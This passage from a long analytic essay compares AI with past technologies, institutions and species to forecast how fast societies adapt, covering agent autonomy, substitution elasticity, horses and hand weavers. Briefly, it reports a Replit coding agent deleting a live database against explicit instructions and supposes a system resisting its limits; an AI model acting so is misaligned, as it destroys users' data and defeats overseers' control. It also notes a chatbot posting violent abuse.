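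They treat those six years as changeable, asking whether computer simulation could replace some testing and how regulators could work differently. They also criticise people who use such delays to protect existing institutions, citing resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. On this view, a historical lag is partly the result of choices, and a society could shorten it by choosing differently.

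Kapoor and colleagues also doubt that results on well-specified tasks carry over to open-ended research. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to check and on other tasks. They had frontier AI agents write research papers, which expert reviewers rejected. This result is compatible with METR's estimate, because AI can greatly speed up research by writing code and running experiments while people still choose the questions.

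In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued that better technical design can't remove obstacles outside the AI. American air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the harm from failing to modernise is obvious. In law, both sides in a dispute may use AI to create more work for each other, so clients gain little. However, they admitted that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

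The disagreement is about which delays a much more capable AI could shorten. It could probably draft a regulation, recruit patients for a trial or plan a new air traffic system much faster, but it could not observe five years of side effects in one year, and airlines, controllers and Congress would still have to agree to the air traffic plan. METR's evidence is a good reason to give short lags more weight, but not yet to drop the precedents, because no direct evidence yet supports the claim that superintelligence would eliminate institutional delays.

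### A moving target

Factory owners who reorganised around electric motors had a fairly stable product to plan for. A plant laid out in 1919 still worked well with the motors of 1929. A firm that starts to redesign its work around AI today can expect several new models to be released before it finishes.

Faster technical progress could shorten the lag. A hospital might plan a second check on every discharge letter that AI drafts, then find that the next model is accurate enough to make the check unnecessary. Better models can also work with a firm's existing forms and software, so the firm has less to change. They can do some of the reorganising too, by writing training material or connecting old databases.

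Faster technical progress could also lengthen the lag, because a new procedure may become obsolete before it has paid for itself. Suppose a redesign costs a firm $100,000 and saves $10,000 a month until a new model makes it obsolete. If it lasts 24 months, it saves $240,000, but if it lasts only eight, it saves $80,000 and the firm would have done better to wait. If AI also halves the cost of the redesign, eight months is long enough to make it worthwhile. The effect on the lag therefore depends on whether AI cuts the cost of reorganising faster than it shortens the life of each new arrangement.

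Public bodies have a similar problem. If a regulator takes two years to approve a diagnostic model, the maker may have already replaced it by then. The regulator may also struggle to judge what the replacement can do. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve.

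One way to find out which effect is stronger is to compare tasks at which AI has improved little with tasks at which it is still improving fast. AI was already good at transcribing speech in 2022, for example, but has become much better at writing software since then. If rapid improvement delays reorganisation, firms should have reorganised more thoroughly around transcription than around coding, after allowing for how much each is worth to them. If rapid improvement makes reorganising easier, they should have reorganised more thoroughly around coding.

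A better test would measure, for each successive generation of models, how long half the firms in an industry take to make a particular change, such as deciding who signs off an audit that AI has drafted. If that time fell with each generation, it would suggest that the lag is shrinking, although some of the gain might come from work firms had already done for earlier models. If firms repeatedly abandoned redesigns or never got past testing, that would suggest the opposite. Some businesses told the St. Louis Fed in 2026 that they were just testing AI. If they are still only testing it two years later, after several better models have come out, they are probably waiting for the technology to settle.

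## Whether a technology that acts on its own belongs with tools

Agency may make AI a different kind of thing from a printing press or a motor. Printers and factory owners decided what their machines did, whereas people now give an AI system a goal and leave it to work out the steps. Rapid improvement does not create this kind of difference, though it may change how long societies take to adapt. If agency matters enough, a forecaster should look at how societies have dealt with newcomers, companies or government departments instead of tools.

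### A test for agency

Companies call many AI products "agents". For a forecast of adaptation, a system has agency to the extent that it chooses its own intermediate steps, acts without a person approving each one, and keeps pursuing its goal when circumstances change.

A log of the system's actions records who chose the steps and who approved them. Whether the system is pursuing a goal is harder to check, because it may get the right result by accident. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose a test for agency, which is roughly whether a system would act differently if its actions affected the world differently. A company that sets a price to maximise profit would change it on learning that customers cared more about price, but a rock that happens to block a pipe would not adjust to a wider pipe.

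In one of their examples, a mouse stands on the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so it ends up where it meant to go only 75 percent of the time. The cheese is on the right 90 percent of the time. If the mouse heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is:

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

Heading left gives the mouse a 0.30 chance of getting the cheese. If the experimenter then puts the cheese on the right only 10 percent of the time, the chances for left and right swap. A mouse that learns this and starts heading left is an agent, while a clockwork mouse that always turns right is not, even though the two behaved identically before the change.

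A thermostat fails the test, because it will not adapt if someone rewires the heater to cool the room. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most AI systems that learn by trial and error, since they stop learning once training ends. Agents built on language models are harder to classify. The model is fixed, but it can read the result of each action before choosing the next. If a command that normally copies a file starts deleting it, an agent that notices and finds another method has adapted without retraining.

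| Technology | Chooses its own steps | Acts without approval of each step | Changes course when circumstances change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printing press | No | No | No |
| Electric motor | No | Yes, once switched on | No |
| Internet router | Yes, within fixed rules | Yes | Yes, if a line fails |
| AI coding agent | Yes | If the user allows it | Often |

Routers do surprisingly well on these three features, so the features alone don't separate AI from all earlier technologies. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) adds the complexity of a system's goals and its generality, meaning the range of tasks it can handle. A router only delivers data, while the same AI agent can repair a website and prepare a budget. Even so, *Defining AI Agents* (2026) notes that no AI system yet operates with full autonomy, which would mean performing all tasks without oversight.

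### Harari's case against print

The historian Yuval Noah Harari thinks agency makes the printing press the wrong comparison. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a short essay about his book *Nexus* (2024), he points out that Gutenberg's press could copy the Bible but could not write a commentary on it or a new holy book, whereas AI can do both. In an interview with the IMF (2024), he called AI the first invention that can make decisions and come up with ideas on its own. People had to choose an atom bomb's target, but AI could choose one itself. At Davos in January 2026, he compared AI to a knife that can decide for itself whether to cut salad or commit murder, according to TeamDay's *Yuval Noah Harari*.

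The point about decisions matters more for adaptation. When a book caused harm, the authorities could pursue its author or printer. If an AI system rejects a loan application, it may be that no person made the decision, and it may be unclear under existing law who is responsible for it.

Harari overstates how new it is for a technology to make decisions. Stock-trading programs were placing orders without human approval long before ChatGPT, and if institutions count as technologies, companies have been making decisions for centuries. His argument is also more useful for ruling out precedents than for finding one, and it includes no estimate of how long people take to adapt to a technology that makes decisions.

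### Autonomy that people grant

Narayanan and Kapoor take the opposite view in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They describe AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, which is partly a prediction and partly advice. They reject both leaving every decision to the AI and making a person approve each one. Constant approval wastes most of the benefit of automation, so people either stop reading what they approve or lose business to less careful rivals.

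Suppose an agent takes 100 actions to finish a job that would take a person an hour. Checking each action for 30 seconds would take 50 minutes, almost as long as doing the job by hand, but checking only the ten actions that would be hard to undo would take five. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest many such compromises, including giving an agent access only to what its task requires and stopping it automatically when it crosses a safety limit. They expect supervising AI to become a growing share of human work, much as factory jobs came to involve watching over machines. They explicitly leave out military AI, so they don't answer Harari's example of the bomb.

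Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how people use this control. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, asks for approval of every action unless the user changes the setting. New users let it run without approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. But experienced users interrupted it more often, in 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. With experience, people seem to watch for problems instead of checking every step.

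The longest 0.1 percent of uninterrupted stretches of AI work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The increase was smooth, with no jump at each new model, which suggests that both users' trust and the models' abilities limited autonomy. If so, users take time to trust models, even with work the models can already do.

These findings support Narayanan and Kapoor, with one worrying exception. Among agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models, people were involved in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 percent on the most complex, where mistakes are probably harder to spot. The figures come from one company, which used Claude to classify the records, and they predate the models of late 2026. They also cannot show whether people could restrain a system that resisted its limits.

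### Less to rebuild

Factory owners had to reorganise around electric motors, which could not adjust to the factory. An AI agent can adjust to an office to some extent, because it takes instructions in ordinary language, as a colleague does, and can use software made for people. The AI Futures Project notes that millions of workers use AI voluntarily, often against company policy. Hardly any of them could have installed and run the prediction software of the 2010s on their own.

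Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of all agent actions in the company's wider data, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. Programmers lead partly because they built the first agents, but their work also suits agents unusually well because it is already on a computer and automatic tests catch many mistakes.

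An AI that works like a colleague still has to learn the job. When people interrupted Claude Code, the most common reason (32 percent) was to correct it or supply missing technical context. When it stopped on its own, 12 percent of the time it lacked a password or other access. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that much of an organisation's knowledge is unwritten, so each organisation has to teach its AI separately. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they mention that OpenAI has sent engineers to work with the tractor maker John Deere, and directly with farmers, to fit AI to their needs.

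Easy installation could even delay the reorganisation of work. A firm that gives an agent one clerk's old duties gets a modest gain immediately, as a mill did when it installed an electric motor but kept its line shafts. The firm then has less reason to ask whether those duties are still necessary. An AI's ability to act on its own should therefore speed up widespread use more than it speeds up reorganisation.

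### Mistakes that take effect

Unlike a misprint, which does nothing until somebody reads it, an AI agent's mistake can do damage before anyone sees it. In July 2025 a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database after he told it to make no changes. Replit responded by separating test databases from live ones and adding a mode in which the agent could only plan. Small error rates also add up over long tasks. If an agent gets each step right 99 percent of the time and never corrects itself, it will complete 50 steps without an error only about 61 percent of the time.

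Agents can also carry out much of a crime. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were backed by the Chinese state had used Claude Code to attack about thirty organisations. Employers and governments have good reason to restrict what agents can access, but each restriction also slows legitimate use.

Narayanan and Kapoor think safety helped determine which self-driving car companies succeeded. California suspended the licence of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and General Motors shut the business down in 2025. Waymo, which expanded more carefully, became the leader. Their comparison covers only four companies, though, and Waymo also had an early start and Google's money.

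Other failures barely slow use. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, began calling itself "MechaHitler" and posting violent abuse after an update. The company briefly took it offline, and the AI Futures Project observes that millions of people then went back to asking it questions. One explanation comes from Narayanan and Kapoor, who compare transport with social media. A crash is easy to trace to a vehicle, whereas researchers still argue over what harm social media has done. Cruise also needed a licence that a regulator could revoke. A forecaster should expect agents to spread slowly where harm is visible and somebody can withdraw permission, and much faster elsewhere, whether or not they are safe there.

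### New staff, companies and species

*AI is not normal technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that Narayanan and Kapoor move too easily from the claim that AI's effects will arrive gradually to the claim that AI is continuous with past technologies. The objection is fair, because things that are not technologies, such as an immigrant community or a new government department, can also grow gradually.

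Past immigration provides a rough base rate for what happens when many new workers arrive. In 1980 the Mariel boatlift brought about 125,000 Cubans to Florida within months and increased Miami's workforce by about 7 percent. The economist David Card found almost no effect on the wages or unemployment of people already there, though George Borjas later found a steep fall in pay among men who had not finished high school. The comparison with AI fails in important ways. Immigrants spend their wages locally, which creates work for others. Each immigrant also has to learn a job separately, whereas a company can copy a trained AI system as many times as its computers allow.

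In his talk at Davos, Harari told the story of the Anglo-Saxon mercenaries who, in the traditional account, came to fight for the Britons and ended up taking much of their land. The story serves as a warning, but it can't be used to estimate how often mercenaries turn on their employers, because people remember those who seized power and forget those who collected their pay and went home.

He also asked whether countries will recognise AI systems as legal persons. Companies already have that status. They own property, sign contracts and outlive their founders, and they pass Kenton and colleagues' test. The United States created the Securities and Exchange Commission to police the markets in 1934, 142 years after New York's stockbrokers signed their founding agreement but less than five years after the crash of 1929. If AI follows this pattern, the timing of the first disaster may matter more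 than the date of the invention. The comparison is weakest where companies depend on people, who can refuse an order, testify in court or go to prison.

The most alarming precedents are encounters between a more capable species and a less capable one. In a 1993 passage quoted in Programmable Mutter's *Understanding AI as a social technology*, the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge wrote that a superintelligent machine would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that nobody can rank species on a single scale of intelligence, and that the relevant measure is power, which people gain from their tools, including AI. The AI Futures Project answers that intelligence, like size, can be hard to define and still allow obvious comparisons, such as that a jumbo jet is larger than a person.

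The AI Futures Project is right that a large enough gap in ability between AI and people would be obvious. The dispute is then about how many kinds of work will come to resemble chess, where Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a person working with a machine can hardly do better than defer to it. Comparisons with rival species still offer little evidence about how societies adapt. Scott Alexander's dozen or so cases of one human species replacing another give a base rate for extinction, and the species that died out had not designed, tested or switched on their rivals. Less capable species also don't always die out. Rats and pigeons do well around people, and chickens have at least become numerous.

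### Markets, bureaucracies and models

Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans think it is a mistake to start from agents at all. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), they compare large models to print, markets and bureaucracies. A price condenses what thousands of buyers and sellers know into one number, and a census sorts millions of people into categories. Both discard detail and help strangers coordinate. A language model does something similar with text, so a person who asks it for a job application letter is drawing on what thousands of earlier applicants wrote.

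They argue that real agents revise their beliefs about the world as evidence comes in and set themselves new goals, while large models only reorganise what people have already written. People have long talked about markets and states as if they had intentions, and chatbots encourage the same habit.

The precedents in this class don't give a single figure for how long adaptation takes, but they show how it happened. Editors, peer review and libel law eventually limited the harm that print could do, and deposit insurance did the same for banking. Farrell and colleagues stress that none of these arose automatically; people had to fight for them and keep revising them.

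Farrell and Shalizi describe one such fight in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*. Nineteenth-century Chicago sorted grain into a few broad grades so that buyers did not have to inspect every load. Grain elevator owners then mixed in just enough good grain to lift poor grain into a higher grade. Farmers knew they were losing money but found it hard to explain how. People who lose out because an AI system has simplified their circumstances may have the same difficulty, which would delay any remedy.

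Models now do more than reorganise text. Coding agents run a program, read the error message and try something else. Farrell and Shalizi still call it a category error to treat models as self-motivated agents in the making, but a system can have agency in the sense that matters here without motives of its own. A benefits office has no motives, yet it chooses its procedures, decides claims without asking the minister, and changes its methods when claimants change theirs. Bureaucracy is the most useful of the rival classes of precedent because it is both a social technology and an agent.

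The comparison also shows that societies will have to give people with unusual cases a way to reach a human being. An official who meets a strange case can rethink what the rule is for, whereas statistical models are least reliable on cases that were rare in their training data, and their output may not show it. Governments have sometimes provided this kind of access from the start. When Parliament created Britain's first national unemployment insurance in 1911, it included local panels to hear appeals.

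## Whether a substitute for human thinking has any precedent

When looms, tractors and telephone exchanges took over people's work, the workers or their children mostly moved into jobs that needed more thought and less muscle or routine. Employment and wages eventually recovered. If AI can also do the new jobs, those recoveries may be a poor guide to what follows. The economist Wassily Leontief raised this worry in 1982, in a passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *Automation and job loss* (2016). He wrote that the machines replacing muscle were giving way to machines that "take over the functions of the human nervous system", and he doubted that human labour would remain the principal factor of production.

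His timing was unlucky, because American unemployment passed 10 percent that year and has mostly been far lower since. Computers went on to take over a great deal of mental work, such as arithmetic, filing and routine checking, and people moved on to other kinds. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers invert matrices at great speed, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. There is therefore a precedent for machines that replace some human thinking, but not for machines that replace nearly all of it. How much that matters depends on how well one kind of work can make up for a shortage of another.

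### The elasticity of substitution

Economists often describe this with a production formula that has two inputs, here machine work M and human work H:

output = [a × M^r + (1 − a) × H^r]^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

The number a is the weight on machine work, and σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution. We start with one unit of each input and equal weights, so output is 1. We then multiply machine work by 100 and keep human work the same.

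If σ is below one, a shortage of either input limits output. When σ is 0.5, output rises only to 1.98 and stays below 2 however much machine work is added. When σ is exactly one, output rises to 10 and can keep growing without limit as machine work is added, though each input's share of income stays the same. If σ is above one, machine work can make up for missing human work, and the economy could in principle run without people. When σ is 2, output rises to about 30, and the machines' share of income rises from 50 to 91 percent.

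Human pay rises in all three cases, because plentiful machine work makes an hour of human work more valuable. Pay can fall when machines take over tasks that people used to do, which increases a. A forecaster therefore needs to know both how easily one task can substitute for another and what share of tasks machines can do. These are easy to confuse. For example, an AI system may be a perfect substitute for a human translator even though more translation is a very poor substitute for surgery.

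### The slowest step

If AI does half of a 100-minute job 100 times faster, the whole job takes 50.5 minutes, making it about 1.98 times faster. This matches the figure above because, with σ at 0.5 and equal weights, the formula amounts to adding up the time each half takes. If AI speeds up 95 percent of the job by the same factor, the job takes 5.95 minutes, or about 17 times faster. If AI speeds up all of it, the job is 100 times faster.

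Most of the gain in speed comes from automating the last part of the job. Automating the first half doubles the job's speed, while automating the last 5 percent multiplies it by six. Near-complete automation therefore appears to have no precedent, although partial automation resembles electricity, which sped up some of a factory's work but left the rest limited by how fast people could work.

Full automation also affects employment differently from partial automation. While half of a job still needs a person, one worker can finish nearly twice as many jobs, and nobody need lose work if customers want twice as many. Once machines can do the whole job, extra demand creates no work for people. Past recoveries in employment relied on that extra demand, so they are useful precedents only while people still do part of each job or have other jobs to move to.

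### A decade of small gains

The economist Daron Acemoglu gets a modest forecast by keeping AI's share of tasks small. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), he relies on Hulten's theorem, which states that a small improvement raises productivity across the economy by the share of tasks it affects multiplied by the average cost saving on them. He estimates that AI could affect about 20 percent of tasks, that firms will find it profitable to automate 23 percent of those within ten years, and that costs will fall by about 14.4 percent where they do:

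0.20 × 0.23 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066

Total factor productivity would then rise by no more than 0.66 percent over a decade. Acemoglu thinks even this may be too high, because the early evidence came from tasks that are easy to learn.

The theorem holds for small changes, so it can't show whether AI will cause a large one. The estimate depends almost entirely on the three inputs, and the figure for cost savings came from experiments with AI systems from 2023 or earlier. The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of those inputs and got an extra 0.7 percentage points of growth a year, roughly ten times Acemoglu's estimate. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that he distinguishes four ways AI could raise productivity, of which taking over tasks is only the first. He also leaves out large scientific breakthroughs, which he does not expect to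 affect the economy within ten years. His estimate is best read as a forecast of what happens if AI stays a minor part of most work.

### Weak links

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, start from the opposite extreme. They ask what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changed. If those tasks account for a share s of the economy, then:

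new output ÷ old output = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

The table applies their formula to three shares.

| Tasks with infinite productivity | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2% of GDP | 1.007 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| All cognitive work, a third of GDP | 1.14 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| Everything except 5% | 2.7 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

The choice of elasticity hardly matters for software, where the gain is small in every column, but it matters a great deal for near-complete automation, where the result ranges from a tripling of output to a vastly larger increase.

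Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of substitution of 0.3, which they take from a review of studies of machinery and labour, though other recent estimates run from 0.4 to 0.7. At 0.3, infinite productivity in all cognitive work would raise GDP by about 19 percent. They also argue that if computing could easily replace other inputs, firms should have spent a growing share of their money on it. Yet computers' share of income in American business fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent, even though a chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s.

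The 19 percent figure assumes that office workers replaced by AI produce nothing elsewhere. If they all moved into the remaining jobs and did them as well as the people already there, labour in those jobs would double, and the same formula would give a gain of about 48 percent. That is still far from an explosion, but it means retraining matters more than the 19 percent figure suggests.

Their simulations over time do let workers move, and they also let AI speed up research. In one simulation, machines keep improving as they have across American business since 1950. Growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent above their old trend. In the other, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth approaches 10 percent a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential task always needs a person.

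Jones and Tonetti ran the slower simulation under three assumptions: every task is eventually automated, 3 percent of tasks are reserved for people forever, or the human share shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. The three economies end up completely different, but their growth is indistinguishable for 75 years, so forecasters could not use slow growth in the early decades to tell which one they were in.

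These numbers are uncertain. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT how many tasks machines had taken over since 1950, a step they call "heroic". Based on its answers, machines have been improving at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks each performs. If automation went half as fast, that minimum falls to 0.1 points. The results have also changed between drafts. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, quoted an early version in which output was 4 percent higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become detectable only after 2100. By July, the fastest scenario had growth at 13 percent in 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). The blogger expects at least 30 percent by then, because he thinks automation will come sooner than Jones is willing to consider.

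The basic argument holds even though the numbers are uncertain. If people still have to do a few tasks, the economy behaves much like past economies, however good its machines are at everything else. Jones also warns that although weak links delay the benefits of AI, they may bring the dangers forward, because a hacker needs to break only one link in a chain.

### Wages that rise until they fall

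*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) examines what happens to wages as machines take over the last human tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can perform every task people can. Korinek and Suh rank tasks by the computing power a machine would need to do them, and assume that the hardest task machines can do gets harder at a constant exponential rate. They set σ at 0.5 in every simulation and vary the number of hard tasks between scenarios.

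| Scenario | Tasks that only people can do | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Shrink by 1% a year, never to zero | Rise roughly in line with output |
| AGI in 20 years | None after year 20 | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| AGI in 5 years | None after year 5 | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Burst of automation | Shrink quickly, then slowly | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

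In the paper's business-as-usual scenario, output grows by about 2 percent a year, as it has for a century. With AGI, output eventually grows by 18 percent a year, while wages settle at what it costs to have a machine do the same work. Under the paper's parameters, that is a little over a third of the starting wage.

Wages collapse before full automation because workers crowd into the few tasks left. Labour stays scarce only as long as each automated task has more capital than each human task has labour. If an economy has ten units of capital for each unit of labour, this condition fails once machines can do ten elevenths of tasks, or 91 percent. Korinek and Suh model a similar case in which the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.2. Wages rise at an increasing rate until machines can do about 80 percent of tasks, and soon afterwards they fall by about 85 percent. We would expect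 to see two centuries of rising wages both in an economy approaching such a threshold and in one that never reaches it.

Investment can reverse the fall in wages. In the burst scenario, firms build enough machines to make human work scarce again, and wages recover because machines still cannot do some tasks. Wages do worse if land or minerals are in fixed supply. Even under business as usual, a fixed input that receives a tenth of income makes wages peak after about ten years. Wages do better if AI also speeds up invention, or if societies reserve enough jobs for people, such as judge and priest.

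The 5 and 20 years in these scenarios come from an estimate of when AGI would arrive, given in May 2023 by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. They don't forecast how long adaptation would take. Firms in the model use a machine as soon as it is available and pays for itself, without having to renegotiate contracts, pass audits or wait for licences. A forecaster who accepts the model's economics still has to add those delays, which would postpone the collapse and might give investment more time to catch up.

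### Horses after the engine

If machines can do nearly every task, the closest precedent may be what happened to horses rather than to any group of people. Leontief (1983), in *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment*, compared workers to farm horses, whose role shrank until tractors had replaced them all. According to Brynjolfsson and McAfee, in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* (2015), the United States had more than 21 million horses and mules in 1900, six times as many as in 1840, but only three million by 1960.

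Demand for horses had survived several earlier threats. *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes how a horse on a canal towpath could move 50 times as much as a horse with a cart. Some people predicted that Britain would need far fewer horses, but trade grew instead. Railways then cut the number of coaches between Liverpool and Manchester from 29 a day to one in about three years, but passengers and freight still had to get to and from the station. The number of horses working in British transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. The petrol engine eventually replaced horses on nearly all kinds of journey, whereas the locomotive had replaced them on only one.

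Economists often answer that people will always have a comparative advantage, meaning some task at which they are least bad relative to machines. Comparative advantage determines which job a worker should do, but it doesn't guarantee that the job pays enough to live on. In the essay's example, a horse can plough one acre a day or haul five ton-miles, and a tractor can plough five acres or haul 50 ton-miles. The horse is relatively better at ploughing, and using it for an acre frees the tractor to haul another ten ton-miles. But if the profit on those ten ton-miles is less than the cost of keeping the horse, the farmer is better off without it.

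Productivity statistics would not have shown that horses were about to be replaced. In *Is technological unemployment inevitable?* (1979), Leontief applied the usual measure of labour productivity, output divided by the number of workers, to the horses on a farm that was switching to tractors. If the harvest stays the same while the number of horses falls, output per horse keeps rising until no horses are left.

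Brynjolfsson and McAfee object that people, unlike horses, can own capital, vote and revolt. People also want some services from other people, including teaching, coaching and the company of a bartender. Owning capital would do little to protect the poorer half of most societies, which owns about 5 percent of the wealth or less. Votes may matter more. Alaskans voted two to one for a fund that invests oil revenue, and in 2014 it paid each eligible resident $1,884. This dividend is a precedent for sharing income that nobody earned by working, though it is far too small to live on.

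The objection is a good one, but it concerns what people would do after their work lost its value and doesn't show that their work would keep its value. A deeper problem with the precedent is that the horses' owners did the adapting. They bought tractors and bred fewer foals, and a society can't handle redundant workers that way. The precedent is still useful as evidence of how slowly replacement can happen. In 1940, almost four decades after American firms began selling petrol tractors, most farms still had horses or mules and no tractor. Even when a machine can do nearly everything a worker does, buyers may take half a century to complete the switch.

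### Hand weavers and stagnant wages

Britain's early factories provide a precedent involving human workers. The economic historian Robert Allen estimated that British output per worker rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 percent. He called this "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of Manchester's workers in the 1840s. Over the next sixty years wages grew faster than output per worker, by 123 percent compared with 90 percent, but the pause had lasted longer than most people's working lives.

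Allen's explanation resembles the race in Korinek and Suh's model. In his account, new machinery raised the demand for capital, profits took a growing share of income, and wages rose only after owners had invested enough of those profits for capital to catch up with the technology. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) notes that labour's share of income has long been fairly stable in industrialised countries, and treats a break in that pattern as one sign of transformative AI. Allen's figures show such a break in Britain, the first country to industrialise, early in its industrialisation.

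What happened to cotton weavers was much like what happened to the horses. Spinning machines made yarn cheap in the late eighteenth century, which created more work for hand weavers. Britain had roughly 240,000 hand weavers in cotton in the 1820s. Power looms then improved, and by 1850 only about 43,000 hand weavers were left. In Bolton, a weaver's weekly pay fell from around 25 shillings in 1805 to about nine in 1820.

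The weavers' wages are weaker evidence against machines than they look. Most of the fall in their wages had already happened by 1820, when Britain had only about 14,000 power looms. Hand weaving was easy to learn, and new workers, including Irish migrants and soldiers home from the wars with France, had crowded into it. The national figures are also open to dispute. Gregory Clark, another economic historian, has a wage series that rises faster than Allen's, and war and bad harvests raised food prices independently of machinery.

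Even so, this is the best of the proposed precedents for forecasting adaptation, because it covers what happened to people. It shows that a country can grow richer for two generations before most workers notice the gains, a much longer lag than electricity's forty years. The recovery is harder to apply to AI, because weavers' grandchildren found work as clerks, engineers and teachers, the kinds of jobs that a substitute for human thinking would also take.

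### Farming, industry and the next growth rate

Robin Hanson compares AI to farming and industry, which each began a new mode of economic growth, rather than to looms and tractors. His doubling times imply that growth sped up by a factor of about 150 with human hunters, 270 with farming and 57 with industry. The world economy now doubles about every 15 years. If AI sped up growth by a factor between the smallest and largest of these, it would double every three weeks to three months. Hanson's own figure is a week or two.

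Jones draws a very different lesson from a shorter record. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) recounts that American income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1870, a period that included the spread of electric power, antibiotics, the transistor and the internet. None of these changed the long-run rate, though growth might have slowed without them. The rate has also stayed the same since the early 1970s, even though an ordinary desktop computer is now about 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of that time.

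Both records can be right, since one covers inventions within the industrial economy and the other covers changes between economies. It is hard to decide which group AI belongs to. Hanson has three changes to work from, and the first two rest on rough estimates of brain size and human population tens of thousands of years ago. The doubling times also don't explain why growth sped up. The bottleneck calculation does offer a test. If many essential tasks still need people, AI belongs with the transistor, and a change like farming becomes plausible only if almost none do.

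Hanson's series also measures the total size of the economy, which can grow with the population even if no one lives better. Farming fed far more people than hunting, but skeletons from many regions suggest that early farmers were shorter and less healthy than the hunters before them. Most of their descendants stayed poor for thousands of years.

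## Methods for choosing and weighting reference classes

Hanson and Jones reached opposite conclusions about growth because they put AI in different reference classes, and neither had a procedure for deciding which class was right. Philosophers, psychologists and statisticians have proposed several such procedures. Some pick a single class, while others weight many past cases by how closely they resemble the new one. Most need more past cases than there have been technological revolutions.

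### The narrowest class with reliable statistics

Reichenbach's rule was to use the narrowest class that contains the case and has adequate statistics. Loui (1986), in *Computing Reference Classes*, illustrates it with a New York Mets home baseball game in which Dwight Gooden will pitch and Keith Hernandez will bat. A forecaster knows how often the Mets win at home, both overall and when Gooden pitches, but has no figures involving Hernandez. Under the rule, the forecaster uses the record from Gooden's home games and ignores Hernandez.

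The philosopher Henry Kyburg made "adequate" more exact by giving each class a range of rates instead of a single rate. A narrower class is better unless its range contains the broader class's range. If the Mets win 30 to 50 percent of home games, and all we know about a narrower class of games is that they win between 0 and 100 percent, we should use the home games. If the ranges are 40 to 80 percent for home games and 10 to 60 percent for the narrower class, they conflict, and we should use the narrower class. When two classes conflict and neither class contains the other, the forecaster can use neither and needs a third class, which usually gives a vaguer answer.

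One way to build a third class is to combine the two. Take the builder Smith again, with 90 percent of hospitals late but only 30 percent of Smith's projects. Draw one hospital and one Smith project at random, and keep only the pairs in which both were late or both were on time. The share of late pairs is:

(0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7) = 0.79

That gives Smith's next hospital a 79 percent chance of running late, although the figures alone are consistent with any chance from zero to 100 percent. The exact estimate comes from treating the two classes as independent evidence. Kyburg's rules permit it only if it does not conflict with anything else the forecaster knows.

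In *On the Preference for More Specific Reference Classes*, Thorn proved that preferring narrow classes gives the most accurate forecasts under any proper scoring rule, meaning one under which forecasters expect to score best by reporting what they believe. The proof compares policies that give the same probability to cases the forecaster can't tell apart. When every member of a group must get the same probability, the best one is the group's own rate. Suppose half of all technologies take more than 20 years to pay off, but eight of the ten technologies of a certain kind do. Giving each of those ten a probability of 0.8 produces an average squared error of 0.16, compared with 0.25 for the general rate of 0.5.

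The proof requires an exact rate for the narrow class. When there isn't one, Thorn estimates it by treating the narrow class as one of the subsets that could be drawn from a broader class. The average rate across all subsets of the same size equals the broad class's rate, so a forecaster with no other information uses that rate.

The narrowest reference class for AI is empty, because no earlier technology could do nearly all kinds of thinking. AI also belongs to broader classes, such as general-purpose technologies and media for text, but none of these contains the others, so forecasters can't rank them by preferring the narrower class.

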